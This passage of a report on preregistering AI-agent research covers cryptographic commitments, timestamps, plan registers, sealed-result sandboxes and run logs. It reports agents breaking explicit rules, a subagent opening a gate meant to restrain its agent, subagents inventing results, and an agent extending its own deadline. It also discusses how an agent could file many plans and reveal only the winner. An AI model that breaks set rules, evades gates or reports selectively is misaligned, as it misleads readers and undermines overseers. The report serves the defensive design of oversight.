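Oota and colleagues also built software that turns the declared approach into the program's control flow. In the version closest to a frozen plan, the agent writes all the steps at the start and can't revise them. The agent solved 52–56% of the household tasks this way, compared with 15–54% when the plan was only advice. But it finished the whole plan within its budget in only 54–73% of tasks, so an operator who enforces a plan must allow enough time and compute to complete it.

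The best result on these tasks, 92% for DeepSeek-V4, came from a version that carries out several plans and keeps the most promising attempt. This is fine for a task like finding a lost mug, but publishing only the most promising attempt at a hypothesis test would be selective reporting.

### Agents with a research question and six days

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation of a research agent. The team gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results, a method the team calls shadow evaluation. One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled through its weights. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent ran Anthropic's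 Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits. The graders rejected both of the agents' papers.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay by members of the same team, reports that the agents did all the engineering but broke explicit rules on exploration time, the frequency of AI reviews and the length of the paper. Each agent had one paid credit for the strongest review tool, but only one agent used it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

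The exploration rule is the most relevant to preregistration. In the personality project, the agent set aside about 42 hours to compare three methods. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. Kirgis and colleagues had also set up a gate that blocked the agent from writing its paper for 48 hours, but a subagent (a second AI that the main one can call on) could open it early by rating the exploration as sufficient. A gate like this offers little protection, because part of the system it should restrain can open it.

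The researchers reviewed the agents' code and model calls and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger claim. Both agents started with ambitious claims but abandoned them and reported negative results. Subagents invented or misrepresented a result five times, and the main agent caught it each time. In a repeat of the tabular-data project, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses and also reported a negative finding, although it spent its entire budget for model use in just over two days.

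This is reassuring about fabrication but less so about whether agents follow their plans. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, wrote that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". An agent can report every number honestly and still have chosen its traits, measures and data during the study.

### Why do agents depart from their plans?

An agent may forget the plan, change it for a good reason, or change it because the results are disappointing. Reminders help with forgetting, while an agent with a good reason needs a way to file an amendment. Only a change driven by results invalidates the p-value, and preventing it requires sealed results or a complete run log.

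Forgetting is the easiest of these to test, because an operator can repeat the plan and see whether compliance improves. Among the four models that Liu and colleagues tested, it improved only for DeepSeek-V3, so forgetting probably explains some of that model's departures and fewer of the others'. Kirgis and colleagues also blame forgetting for the broken rules in their study. Their agents acknowledged the rules early on but ignored them after the software had condensed the history of the run to save space. But a bug wiped the agent's working memory 14 times in one project and five times in the other, and both agents failed in much the same way, which is only weak evidence against forgetting because there were just two runs.

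Some departures look sensible. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the fault when the issue was easy and to follow the plan more closely when it was hard. Liu and colleagues also found that each model solved some issues only when it had no plan, between 4 and 16 per model after allowing for random variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty test and then waste effort trying to pass it. But agents also depart from plans out of habit. Devstral-small often reproduced the fault before patching the code, as it does by default, even when the plan reversed that order. A reader couldn't tell from a log of its actions whether it had a good reason or was repeating a pattern from training.

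None of these agent studies can separate changes driven by results from changes with other causes. A programmer should change course when a test fails, and an agent looking for a mug should skip the remaining cupboards once it finds one, although the program that Oota and colleagues used could count skipping them as a broken plan. The early stop in the personality project followed a positive result, but it could equally have come from a tendency to rush or a forgotten rule. The experiments on selection among results give better evidence of result-driven changes because they varied the scores or the user's request and recorded how the agent's choices changed.

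The same approach would work for a frozen plan. In the probe study, the operator could randomly assign agents to see a gain above or below the threshold, then count how often each group drops seeds or changes the test. Forgetting the plan should affect both groups about equally. If agents dropped "unstable" seeds mainly when the claim was about to fail, the results would be causing the change.

The human and agent figures also measure different things. Goldacre and colleagues and Claesen and colleagues counted undisclosed changes, whereas the agent studies counted all departures, disclosed or not. The 89% in psychology and the 12–68% of maintained plans therefore can't show whether agents are more or less faithful to their plans than people are.

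Most of the agent evidence comes from coding, with some from web and household tasks. In these settings a plan is advice, and success depends on whether the solution works. Liu and colleagues argue against maximising compliance. An agent might behave better if its instructions said that the plan was binding and that it had to report every change, but these studies did not test that. Liu and colleagues suggest adapting their measure to science, with phases such as hypothesis, experiment and analysis. The adapted measure would detect an agent that skipped the experiment, but an agent that dropped three of its ten seeds would still complete every phase in order and score a perfect 1.

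## What does a cryptographic commitment prove about a research plan?

To judge whether an agent kept to its plan, a reader needs the plan as it stood before the results came in. A cryptographic commitment lets the reader confirm that nobody has altered the plan since the agent committed to it. A dated text file doesn't, because the agent can change both the text and the date. If an outside party also vouches for the date of the commitment, the reader knows that the plan existed by then. Both checks take little effort and are very reliable, but an agent can pass them and still mislead the reader.

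### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash or digest. Preregistrations mostly use SHA-256, whose hashes are 256 bits long and usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The only known practical way to recover a file from its hash is to guess files and hash each guess.

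A commitment combines the plan with a nonce, a random number that the agent generates for this one purpose and keeps secret for now:

c = H(plan, nonce)

The agent publishes c before the run, and the plan and nonce afterwards. Anyone can then recompute H(plan, nonce) and compare it with c. The commitment is binding if the agent can't find a different plan and nonce that give the same c. It is hiding if nobody can learn anything useful about the plan from c alone.

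Binding can fail if the boundary between the plan and the nonce is unclear. Suppose the agent adds the nonce directly after a plan that ends with "p-value below 0.05". If the nonce starts with a 9, the agent could later claim that the 9 belonged to the plan and the threshold was 0.059. A nonce of fixed length, such as 32 bytes, prevents this because everyone knows where the plan ends.

Cryptographers also use commitments to establish which of two things came first. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), a paper on proving that a developer trained a model, notes that committing to the data forces a forger to create all of it before submitting the proof. Similarly, an agent that wants its committed plan to fit the results must already have those results when it commits.

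### Committing the probe plan

For the probe study, the procedure has six steps:

1. The agent serialises the plan, which means writing it to a file in a fixed format. The file names the model, layer, text classifier, metric, seeds, test questions, statistical test and both conditions for success.
2. It hashes the plan, the analysis script and the environment file, which lists the exact software versions. It writes the three hashes into a fourth file, the manifest, and hashes the manifest with a nonce to get c.
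3. It sends c to a timestamping service.
4. Once it has the timestamp, it starts the confirmatory run.
5. It publishes the four files, the nonce and the proof of the timestamp along with the results.
6. A reader recomputes the hashes, compares them with c, and checks that the timestamp is earlier than the first entry in the run log.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) used a very similar procedure for an experiment on whether language models check outdated memories. The manifest covered 23 files, including the prompts, the hypotheses with their thresholds, the exclusion rules and the analysis script. Nakayashiki sent it for timestamping at 23:05:06 UTC on 25 August 2026 and added a record of its hash to the project's repository at 23:06:19. The program that ran the experiment would not start without that record, and it saved its first result at 23:06:42.

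The analysis script belongs in the manifest because even a careful written plan can be ambiguous. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) preregistered four studies of harnesses (the prompts, settings and other software around a language model). The plan for the first study gave a general rule for when a claim fails, followed by two special cases that didn't cover everything in the rule. One claim failed under the general rule but was inconclusive if only the special cases counted. Xu and Chen noticed this ambiguity after seeing the results, but their frozen code applied the general rule, so they could settle the question without choosing a reading to suit the outcome.

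A hash depends on every byte of a file, so a change in how a plan is serialised changes the hash even if the content stays the same. Git, the standard program for tracking versions of files, can change a text file's line endings when someone copies it to another computer, and the hash then no longer matches. *prereg*, a free command-line tool for freezing plans, switches this conversion off for the files it freezes. *ContextEcho* (2026) hashed 15 plan documents and then removed the author line from six of them for anonymous review. Those six failed the check, although the plans themselves had not changed. PRML, an open format for AI evaluations, reduces the problem with a strict layout for nine fields, such as the metric, threshold, dataset and seed, so that different programs produce identical bytes from the same content.

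### Does the plan need to stay secret?

Without a nonce, a reader may be able to guess a short plan from its hash. Suppose the reader knows the template of the probe plan but not the choices the agent made. There are 32 possible layers, 5 metrics, 10 thresholds for the gain, 4 statistical tests and 6 text classifiers:

32 × 5 × 10 × 4 × 6 = 38,400 possible plans

If the plan is hashed without a nonce and there are few plausible plans, a reader can hash all of them on a laptop in under a second and see which one matches. With a random 256-bit nonce, the reader would have to try about 10^77 nonces for each plan, which is too many to search.

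Xu and Chen ran into a version of this problem. In one part of their first study, they deliberately reproduced a fault that put the correct answer into the request sent to the model. They kept lists of the requests' hashes, and one of the researchers uploaded the lists to a chatbot by mistake. For some questions the rest of the request was already known, so anyone with the lists could have recovered the answer by trying each candidate and comparing hashes. There was no sign that anybody had tried, but Xu and Chen excluded the seven affected questions from their analyses.

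Secrecy is useful when a plan contains held-out answers, when a competitor might copy the idea, or when an AI system under test might read the plan. Otherwise the agent can publish the whole plan with its hash, and a nonce adds nothing. Binding and the date matter in every case, because without them the plan isn't evidence. A drawback of secrecy is that a reader who sees ten hashes can't tell whether they stand for ten different studies or ten attempts at the same one.

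### Who vouches for the date?

A hash contains no date, so someone has to record when it existed. The common ways of doing this differ in how much the reader has to take on trust and how long the agent has to wait.

| Record | Whom or what the reader has to trust | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Private repository | The author | None |
| Public repository | The author for the stated date, the host or an archive for the upload | Little or none |
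| Registry such as OSF | The registry | Up to 48 hours for approval |
| Timestamp authority (RFC 3161) | The authority that signs the hash and time | Seconds |
| OpenTimestamps | The Bitcoin blockchain | Usually a few hours |

In a private repository, the date of each saved version comes from the author's computer, and the author can rewrite the whole history. Several papers from 2026 acknowledge this limitation. Xu and Chen recorded the freeze times of their first three studies only in a private repository, so readers can check that the published plans match the frozen files, but not when Xu and Chen froze them. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists the hashes and local file times of 16 plan documents but states that "a deposit made now cannot prove when a document was written". *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition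 points of collective truth-finding* (2026) likewise describes its times as local records, with no outside timestamp or registry. The recorded times may well be accurate, but readers have no way to check them.

A public repository is better because other people can copy it. However, the date shown beside a version comes from the author's computer, so an outsider needs evidence of when the author uploaded it. One source is Software Heritage, an archive that takes dated snapshots of public code. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) used it to date its protocol before generating any random seeds. A private repository's server may still have a log of uploads. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) offers its log on request.

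The Open Science Framework (OSF) is a public registry that records the date of each registration itself and keeps a copy the author can't alter. A registration can contain the plan or just hashes. For *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), researchers registered hashes of their study files at four points between 13 and 16 October 2026 and kept the registrations private until the paper appeared. They recorded the changes they made between those points in a private repository, so readers have to trust them about the exact dates of those changes.

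OSF was built for people, and its approval process is slow for an agent whose experiments take minutes. According to the documentation for *prereg*, a new registration takes effect when every administrator of the project approves it by email, or after 48 hours if nobody objects. An administrator can cancel it before then, which deletes it from OSF. An agent with access to that email could therefore submit ten plans, run all ten experiments, and cancel the registrations for the nine that failed.

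#### How OpenTimestamps works

OpenTimestamps dates a hash by means of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that many computers around the world copy and check. The agent sends its hash to servers called calendars, without needing an account or revealing the plan. A calendar collects hashes from many users and combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash is left. With four users, this is

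root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

The calendar puts the root into a Bitcoin transaction. The owner of h₁ keeps a proof file containing h₂ and H(h₃, h₄). With these, a reader can recompute the root from h₁ and look it up in the blockchain. Even with a million users, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. To fake an old date, someone would have to rebuild the block from that date and every block since, which takes an enormous amount of computation.

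The block shows the latest time the plan could have been written, which can be some time after the agent submitted it. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) timestamped the plan for each step of its study this way. In three steps, the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the evidence that the plan came first is the study's own logs. Nakayashiki started only 96 seconds after submitting the manifest, so the blockchain alone probably can't show that the plan came first. An agent can avoid this problem by waiting for the block before starting, or by also getting a signature from a timestamp authority, which takes seconds. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) used both methods, and obtained its timestamps before generating the random numbers that assigned the experimental conditions.

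If a hash has an early date, the file can be published much later. Nakayashiki uploaded the complete package to OSF only after the original experiments and says this upload is "not a preregistration". But all 23 files match the manifest from before the run, so a reader who accepts a date for the manifest can accept the same date for the files. For later experiments, Nakayashiki uploaded the package before running them.

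### What an early date leaves open

An early timestamp doesn't rule out PARKing because, as the documentation for *prereg* puts it, "a timestamp bounds when something existed, never when work began." If the agent wrote its plan after a secret first run and then repeated the run with the same seeds, the hashes would match and the timestamp would precede the official run.

Logs of earlier activity can help show that nobody peeked before committing to a plan. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* reports a search of the project's language model session records. The first session with a question about a claim from either benchmark began nine minutes after the first plan. This is better evidence against peeking than a hash, but the logs come from the researchers' own machines. Whoever controls the data and compute can do more, for example by releasing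 the random seeds only after the agent has committed.

Researchers can also make a valid commitment and then see results too early. The plan for *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* required all sixty models to finish before any were evaluated, but the researchers' software evaluated each one as it finished. They had therefore seen outcomes when they corrected a count in their manifest from 1,224 to 2,448. The correction may have been innocent, and they report no change to the science in response to the outcomes, but the snapshots can't show whether the early results influenced them.

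A hash is not evidence that a plan is any good, since even a vague plan such as "We will compare the detectors using suitable metrics" has a valid SHA-256 hash.

A hashed script also doesn't prove that the agent ran it. The reported numbers could come from another script, or the agent could skip a step. Xu and Chen registered their fourth study on OSF and promised to commit hashes of the exact requests before the first call in the replication stage. They didn't, and they recorded the deviation only when a review pointed it out after the results were known. They then labelled every result of that study descriptive rather than confirmatory. Registration didn't prevent the mistake, but it gave the reviewer a fixed plan to compare the work with.

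### Ten committed plans, one revealed

The most serious gap for research agents is the overissuing that Yamada described, because a commitment to one plan reveals nothing about any others. Suppose the agent commits to ten plans for the probe study, runs them all faithfully and reveals only one that succeeded. If the probe has no real advantage and the tests are independent, the chance that the agent has something to reveal is

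1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

The reader sees one precise plan, a valid timestamp, a matching hash and a p-value below 0.05, just as in an honest study with a 5% error rate.

The other nine plans also make a positive result less persuasive. Suppose the reader starts with even odds that the probe has a real advantage, and each test would detect a real advantage 80% of the time. A positive result from a single plan multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16, and raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 94%. With ten independent tries, at least one positive result is almost certain if the advantage is real and has a 40% chance if it isn't, so the odds rise by a factor of only about 2.5 and the reader's confidence rises to 71%.

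With timestamps, an agent can easily commit to several plans and reveal only one, and this is hard to notice. OpenTimestamps requires no account, so nobody can look up an agent's other commitments. Hashes with nonces look like random numbers until the agent reveals the plans. OSF registrations are easier to trace, but they can stay private for up to four years.

The remedy is one numbered register that lists every commitment. The operator of the sandbox keeps it, and the agent can add entries but can't delete or edit them. Each entry could contain

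entry n = (n, time, research question, cₙ, H(entry n − 1))

The last item links the entries. If someone removes entry 4, the hash stored in entry 5 no longer matches anything. The link doesn't expose the removal of the newest entry, a weakness *prereg* acknowledges in its own log, so the operator also has to publish the current number and latest hash regularly.

A report then has to give its plan's number and account for every other entry on the same question. A plan that the agent never reveals counts as another try. With ten plans, the correction for repeated tries sets the threshold for each at 0.005. If nobody knows in advance how many plans there will be, the operator can set the threshold for plan n at

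αₙ = 0.05 / (n(n + 1))

These thresholds add up to at most 0.05 no matter how many plans the agent files, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive within 5%. The first plan needs a p-value below 0.025 and the tenth needs one below about 0.00045, so an agent has good reason to file its best plan first.

Some researchers already publish parts of such a register. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists every study in its project with its size and status. *The Agent Knew* (2026) has a table of locked plans with their times, the beginnings of their hashes and any deviations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports on 88 registered predictions. The commitment came before the result for 83 of them and after it for two, while the other three have no recorded run time to compare.

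Researchers can also use a register to disclose that a plan came too late. For *The Recall Trap* (2026), researchers fixed the design of one control experiment before running it but about a day after seeing the main result. They decline to call it preregistered, because the main result could have influenced the design.

Readers can also see failures when a whole plan is public. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, predicted that two agents would fail together less often if their models came from different companies. The data did not support this, and the researchers reported the null result and released the preregistration. Readers can easily spot a hypothesis left out of the results when they have the plan, but to spot a missing plan they need a complete list of plans, and in the projects above the researchers kept that list themselves.

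An operator who wants a positive result could keep two registers and show only one. The sponsor should therefore choose the register before the study begins, reject any plan that isn't in it, and preferably have someone other than the operator keep it. Someone also has to decide which entries address the same question, since an agent could describe ten attempts at one hypothesis as ten separate studies. The operator can make such relabeling harder to hide by revealing all the plans on a fixed date, including the abandoned ones, so that readers can judge which plans test the same hypothesis.

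## How can a sandbox keep results sealed until the plan is fixed, and record every run?

A timestamp shows that a plan existed by a certain date, but the agent may already have known the results by then. A sandbox operator can prevent this because the operator supplies the agent's data, random seeds and computing time. During planning, the agent works without the outcomes (in the probe study, the labels that mark each answer as true or false). Once the agent has frozen its plan, a gate releases what the confirmatory run needs.

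The agent must not be able to open the gate itself, as a subagent could in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. Psychologists follow a similar rule when they hide results from themselves while working on an analysis. According to *Flexible Yet Fair*, a post on the Bayesian Spectacles blog, this requires at least two parties, a data manager who hides the outcome and an analyst who designs the analysis. In a sandbox, the operator's software can do the data manager's job.

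### The probe study in two phases

The operator might divide the materials for the probe study like this:

| Material | Planning phase | Confirmatory phase |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and data schema | Available | Available |
| Made-up rows in the right format | Available | Available |
| Training questions with labels | Withheld | Available to the frozen script |
| The 2,000 test questions | Withheld | Available to the frozen script |
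| Test labels | Withheld | Held by a scoring service |
| Random seeds | Withheld | Available to the frozen script |
| Compute | Enough for debugging | Enough for the 20 planned training runs |

A data schema lists the fields of a dataset with their types and permitted values. Here, each row has a question, an answer and a label of 0 or 1. With the schema and some made-up rows, the agent can write and debug its whole program before it sees any real data.

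The operator should make up these rows from the schema alone. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* (Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues, 2022) suggests that researchers who can't share an original dataset use synthetic data that preserve the associations between variables. Such data would be a poor choice here because the operator wants to hide the association between the probe's score and the label.

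To keep results sealed, the sandbox has to hide the test questions as well as the labels. The agent is a language model, so it could work out which of many answers are false just by reading them.

When the agent submits its plan, the gate checks that the plan is in the register and has an outside timestamp. It also checks that the script matches the committed hash and runs without errors on the made-up rows. It then starts the script in a fresh workspace with no network connection. The script trains both detectors with each of the 10 seeds and sends their scores for the test questions to the scoring service. The service calculates the 20 AUROCs and returns them together, because an agent that saw them one at a time could stop the run while the gain looked good.

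Because the test labels never leave the scoring service, every look at the outcomes leaves a record there.

### Seeds that nobody could know in advance

An operator could pick the seeds and keep them secret, but readers would have to trust that it didn't try several sets first. A public randomness beacon removes the need for this trust. It publishes a new random number at regular intervals, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that does so every minute. The plan names a rule in advance, such as "the first value published at least ten minutes after the timestamp". If R is that value, c is the commitment to the plan and H is a hash function, the seeds are

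seedᵢ = H(R, c, i), for i = 1 to 10

Nobody can know the seeds when the agent commits to its plan, but anyone can recompute them later. An agent can abandon its plan and file another to get different seeds, but the abandoned plan stays in the register.

Shin and colleagues used a simpler version in their study of programs that play a video game. They froze and hashed the plan for each experiment before opening its seeds, and kept separate ranges of seeds for design, training and evaluation. They also found that new seeds don't always produce new data, since their 200 seeds gave only 103 distinct games and 98 of the seeds led to the same game. So they counted distinct games rather than seeds in their statistics.

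The probe study has a similar weakness, because every seed faces the same questions. Suppose the choice of questions contributes a standard deviation of 0.010 to the measured gain, and the average over ten seeds contributes 0.005. If an agent had secretly rehearsed the study on the same questions with other seeds, the correlation between the chance errors in the rehearsal and the official run would be

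0.010² / (0.010² + 0.005²) = 0.8

so the rehearsal would be a very good guide to the result. The beacon should therefore choose the test questions as well. If it draws 2,000 from a sealed pool of 20,000, a rehearsal on a different random 2,000 would have only about 200 questions in common with the real test.

### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists have long hidden results from themselves, a practice they call blind analysis. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes how Dunnington measured the electron's charge-to-mass ratio in 1933. The answer depended on an angle in the apparatus. Dunnington asked a machinist to choose an angle near 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when the analysis was complete and ready to publish.

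In PsyPost's *‘Blind analysis’ could reduce bias in social science, biology research* (2015), the physicist Saul Perlmutter says that people tend to look for errors only when a result surprises them, which pulls their conclusions towards earlier ones. In a possible example from Roodman, published measurements of one ratio of particle lifetimes agreed so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time.

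Physicists adapt the method to the measurement. When they search for a rare event, they hide the region of the data where it would appear until they have fixed their selection rules and estimated the background. When they measure a quantity precisely, they can hide the answer itself. The fitting program of an experiment called KTeV displayed

hidden value = s × true value + C

where the sign s (1 or −1) and the constant C were random and secret. The researchers could see that a change in their analysis moved the result, but not in which direction. They lifted the blind a week before they announced the value.

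A scoring service could do the same with the gain in AUROC. In the earlier case, dropping three "unstable" seeds raised the mean gain from 0.0175 to 0.025. With s = −1 and C = 0.11, the agent would instead see the mean fall from 0.0925 to 0.085. It could tell that these seeds affect the mean and check them for faults, but not whether dropping them would help its claim. The service would also have to hide the two separate AUROCs, because their difference is the gain. BABAR, another physics experiment, had to disguise its plots as well as its numbers for this reason.

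This arrangement is more flexible than a complete seal. Baldwin and colleagues note that real data often violate the assumptions of a preregistered analysis, such as when too many values are missing. With a blinded result, an agent can find such problems and decide how to handle them before it learns the answer. Any analysis it adds after seeing the answer needs a label. Robert MacCoun, a social scientist who promotes the method with Perlmutter, told Stanford News (2015) that researchers should report these analyses as "post-blind" and therefore less credible.

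*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) explains that a physics collaboration also has to agree beforehand to accept whatever result appears. The same paper notes that blinding relies on the members' good faith not to look. Access controls in a sandbox are a better guarantee that an agent won't look. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) describes an unwritten rule against changing anything after unblinding, unless leaving it unchanged would look stupid. Its example is a search for dark matter in which every candidate event occurs at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month. An agent needs this exception too, but it must disclose any change it makes.

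How well blinding works is less clear than its popularity suggests. Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* lists the discoveries of the Higgs boson and gravitational waves among the uses of blinding, but both discoveries would presumably have held up without it. A case described in the neutrino paper is more suggestive. After Luis Alvarez recommended blind analysis to a group that had claimed to find free quarks, the group published no further results on them. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, considers the standard argument for blinding and reaches a different conclusion about its value. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) themselves call the effectiveness of blinding and preregistration an empirical question.

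They also see motivation as a problem, because blinding makes it harder for researchers to get the results they want. In a sandbox, the operator can impose blinding. Blind analysis also takes physicists extra time, but that should matter less here because software can hide the results.

Blinding is hardest when nobody knows where a finding might appear. Roodman notes that searches for unknown particles have no single region to hide, although they may be the most vulnerable to bias. An agent that searches a dataset for anything interesting has the same problem. It would do better to treat its findings as hypotheses and test them on sealed data.

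### Data that people already have

An operator can't seal a dataset that has been public for years, but it can at least record who has used it. *Enabling Confirmatory Secondary Data Analysis by Logging Data Checkout* proposes a system modelled on library loans, with records that researchers can use to show they registered their plan before they had access to the data. Such records are needed because some researchers register late. Baldwin and colleagues cite a review of 323 clinical trials, which found that researchers had registered 45 (14%) only after finishing the study.

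In the version that Baldwin and colleagues describe, the people in charge of a dataset record who accessed which data and when, and a preregistration links to each author's access history. Without such a record, the authors declare their earlier access themselves, which depends on their honesty and memory. *Establishing a low-threshold data checkout system using REDCap*, by Kirtley, Lafit and colleagues, shows how to set up a checkout system with existing software for managing research data.

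A sandbox can easily log every file that an agent opens. It is harder to decide whose access the log should track. A user could explore the data with one agent and then ask a new one, which has no record of opening the data, to preregister the best finding. The log therefore has to cover the user and every earlier session on the project.

### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a protocol that keeps results sealed without anyone having to guard them. It applies to studies that use a language model to produce or label data, such as sorting thousands of documents into categories. The researcher settles the procedure on current models and preregisters it, together with a rule for which future models are eligible. The first eligible model released afterwards produces the data for the confirmatory analysis, so nobody can tune the prompt to that model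 before the plan is fixed.

The plan must include the full prompts, the sampling settings, and an eligibility rule precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. It must also define invalid outputs and state how many disqualify a model. Without a limit fixed in advance, a researcher could use invalid outputs as an excuse to exclude a model that gave an unwelcome answer.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two questions with known answers. In one task, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated. The researchers assumed that none were, because the reviews predate widely available language models. In the other task, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs. The researchers counted a setup as a successful hack if it labelled at least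 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

They ran 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The configurations differed in the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model judged items singly or in batches of ten. For every hack, they checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model with valid outputs:

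mitigation rate = hacks that failed on the next model / hacks with a next model to test

| Test | Hacks | Failed on the next model | Mitigation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5–87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2–83.7% |

Most of these models were already out when the researchers designed the test, so the researchers also followed their own protocol. They preregistered it on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had hacked the model before it, GPT 5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. Seven is a very small sample, and GPT 5.4 was not on the preregistered list of pilot models because it had come out shortly before. The researchers disclose this, and using GPT 5.4 did not make their result look stronger, since none of the five hacks of GPT 5.3, the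 model before that, carried over to Grok 4.20.

Their published figures also suggest why the protocol works. In the diary task, 44 of 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) were hacks. After a configuration hacked one model, it hacked the next one 27% of the time, which is only slightly more often, so most of these hacks were probably luck. Even a model that chose days by coin toss would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time.

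The hacks in the review task were more systematic. Only 12% of all combinations were hacks, but 26% of those hacks carried over to the next model. Four of the six that carried over used batches of ten reviews, a format that apparently misled several models in the same way. Testing on a new model protects well against luck, but less well against a flaw that many models share.

A researcher might try to beat the protocol by preregistering whichever configuration had the strongest effect on the latest model, or the one that had hacked the most models so far. The mitigation rate stayed at 60% or more under both strategies. When Thomas and colleagues considered each company's models separately, the rate was at least 50%, though some of those groups were tiny. They also resampled the diaries so that the second day was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected these true effects about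 as often as a repeat with the same model did.

Waiting for a better model would not be enough. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked with at least one configuration, and a researcher free to search could have found it. The commitment prevents that search. It adds little delay, since the median wait for a new model was 10.3 days and the mean was 14.5.

The protocol suits studies in which a language model labels data, grades other systems or serves as the experimental subject, especially if the claim should hold for language models in general. It can't test a claim about one existing model. It only partly suits the probe study, which needs access to a model's activations. The agent would have to preregister that study for the next model with downloadable weights, and replace the choice of layer with a rule such as "two-thirds of the way through the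 network". The release date doesn't keep results sealed from a company's own staff, who can use a model before its release.

The evidence comes from two tasks with two possible answers each, and the researchers used fixed thresholds instead of p-values. At the 5% significance level, a diary hack would have needed to reach 59% rather than 53%. The protocol may do better or worse with free-form answers or finer categories.

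### What the agent may know anyway

A sandbox controls what reaches the agent during the study, but the model may have already learned the results in training. If someone has published a comparison of probes and text classifiers on the same questions, the model may have memorized which method did better, and perhaps the labels too. Baldwin and colleagues warn that just reading earlier studies of a dataset can bias a researcher, and a language model has been trained on far more of them than any person has read. The best protection is test data written after the model's training ended.

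Memory from earlier sessions is easier to block. Fujimura, who let agents choose their own research questions, gave the research sessions a separate configuration directory so that they couldn't see the user's notes and earlier conversations. But the agents were only instructed not to read the directories of earlier runs, and no access control prevented it. All five runs considered the same satellite dataset, and four used it in the final study. Fujimura says that no run could see another and attributes the overlap to the procedure and the model. This is plausible, because the procedure required recent technology with open data, but blocking the directories would have ruled out, with almost no effort, the possibility that agents copied from earlier runs.

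Agents can also learn results from one another, for example through a shared folder or code repository. Suppose five agents work on the probe question and one finishes early. If the other four can read its report, they are no longer blind. The operator can separate their workspaces and release all the results on the same day. Physicists have a related rule for when several groups analyse the same data. The neutrino paper advises the groups to decide how to present the joint result before anyone compares the numbers.

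No access control can stop an agent from predicting the outcome. Miao and colleagues' classifier could often predict the sign of an estimate from a description of the analysis, and a capable agent may be able to do the same. Predicting is less harmful than peeking, because a prediction made without the test data doesn't reveal the chance variation in the official run, so the test keeps its 5% error rate. But the agent can still choose an unfair test, such as a comparison between the probe and a text classifier that it expects to be weak, and only a review of the plan can catch that.

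### Recording every run

Even if the outcomes stay sealed until the plan is frozen, an agent can run the plan several times and report the best attempt. To detect this, readers need a log of every run, including those that crashed or that the agent abandoned.

In Fujimura's system, the agent keeps append-only records, meaning that it can add entries but should not remove any. The records include the plans, a timeline of events, the evidence for each claim, and every call to a paid model with its request, response and cost. One command regenerates all the reported numbers. Using these records, an AI reviewer reproduced the numbers in all five first drafts. It also found that one draft broke a rule in the agent's own plan. The planned control tests on scrambled data had produced changes as large as those from the real data, but the abstract presented the effect without the qualification that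 the plan required. The agent then rewrote its conclusion.

The records also contained mistakes. In three runs, the software condensed the agent's conversation, and the agent then mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. In one of these runs, it noticed and withdrew the extra entry. Fujimura could correct the times only because a separate management agent had kept its own records. These errors were accidental, but an agent may also deliberately alter a log it has permission to edit, so another party should keep the authoritative copy.

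For the probe study, the sandbox would write a log entry before each job starts and another when it ends. If the log recorded only finished jobs, an agent could stop a disappointing run just before the end and leave no trace. The opening entry would hold the plan number, the hashes of the code and data, the settings, the seed and the time. The closing entry would add the hash of the output, the computing time and the reason the job stopped. Hashes would link the entries, as they do in the register of plans, and the operator would regularly send the latest hash to an outside party.

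A hash chain can't reveal a run that never entered the log, but the computing bill sometimes can:

unexplained compute = metered compute − compute of all logged runs

Suppose the 20 planned training runs take two hours each on a graphics processor (GPU). The log accounts for 40 GPU-hours, but the provider's meter shows 46. Loading data may explain some of the difference, but six hours is enough for three unlogged runs, so the operator should ask for an explanation.

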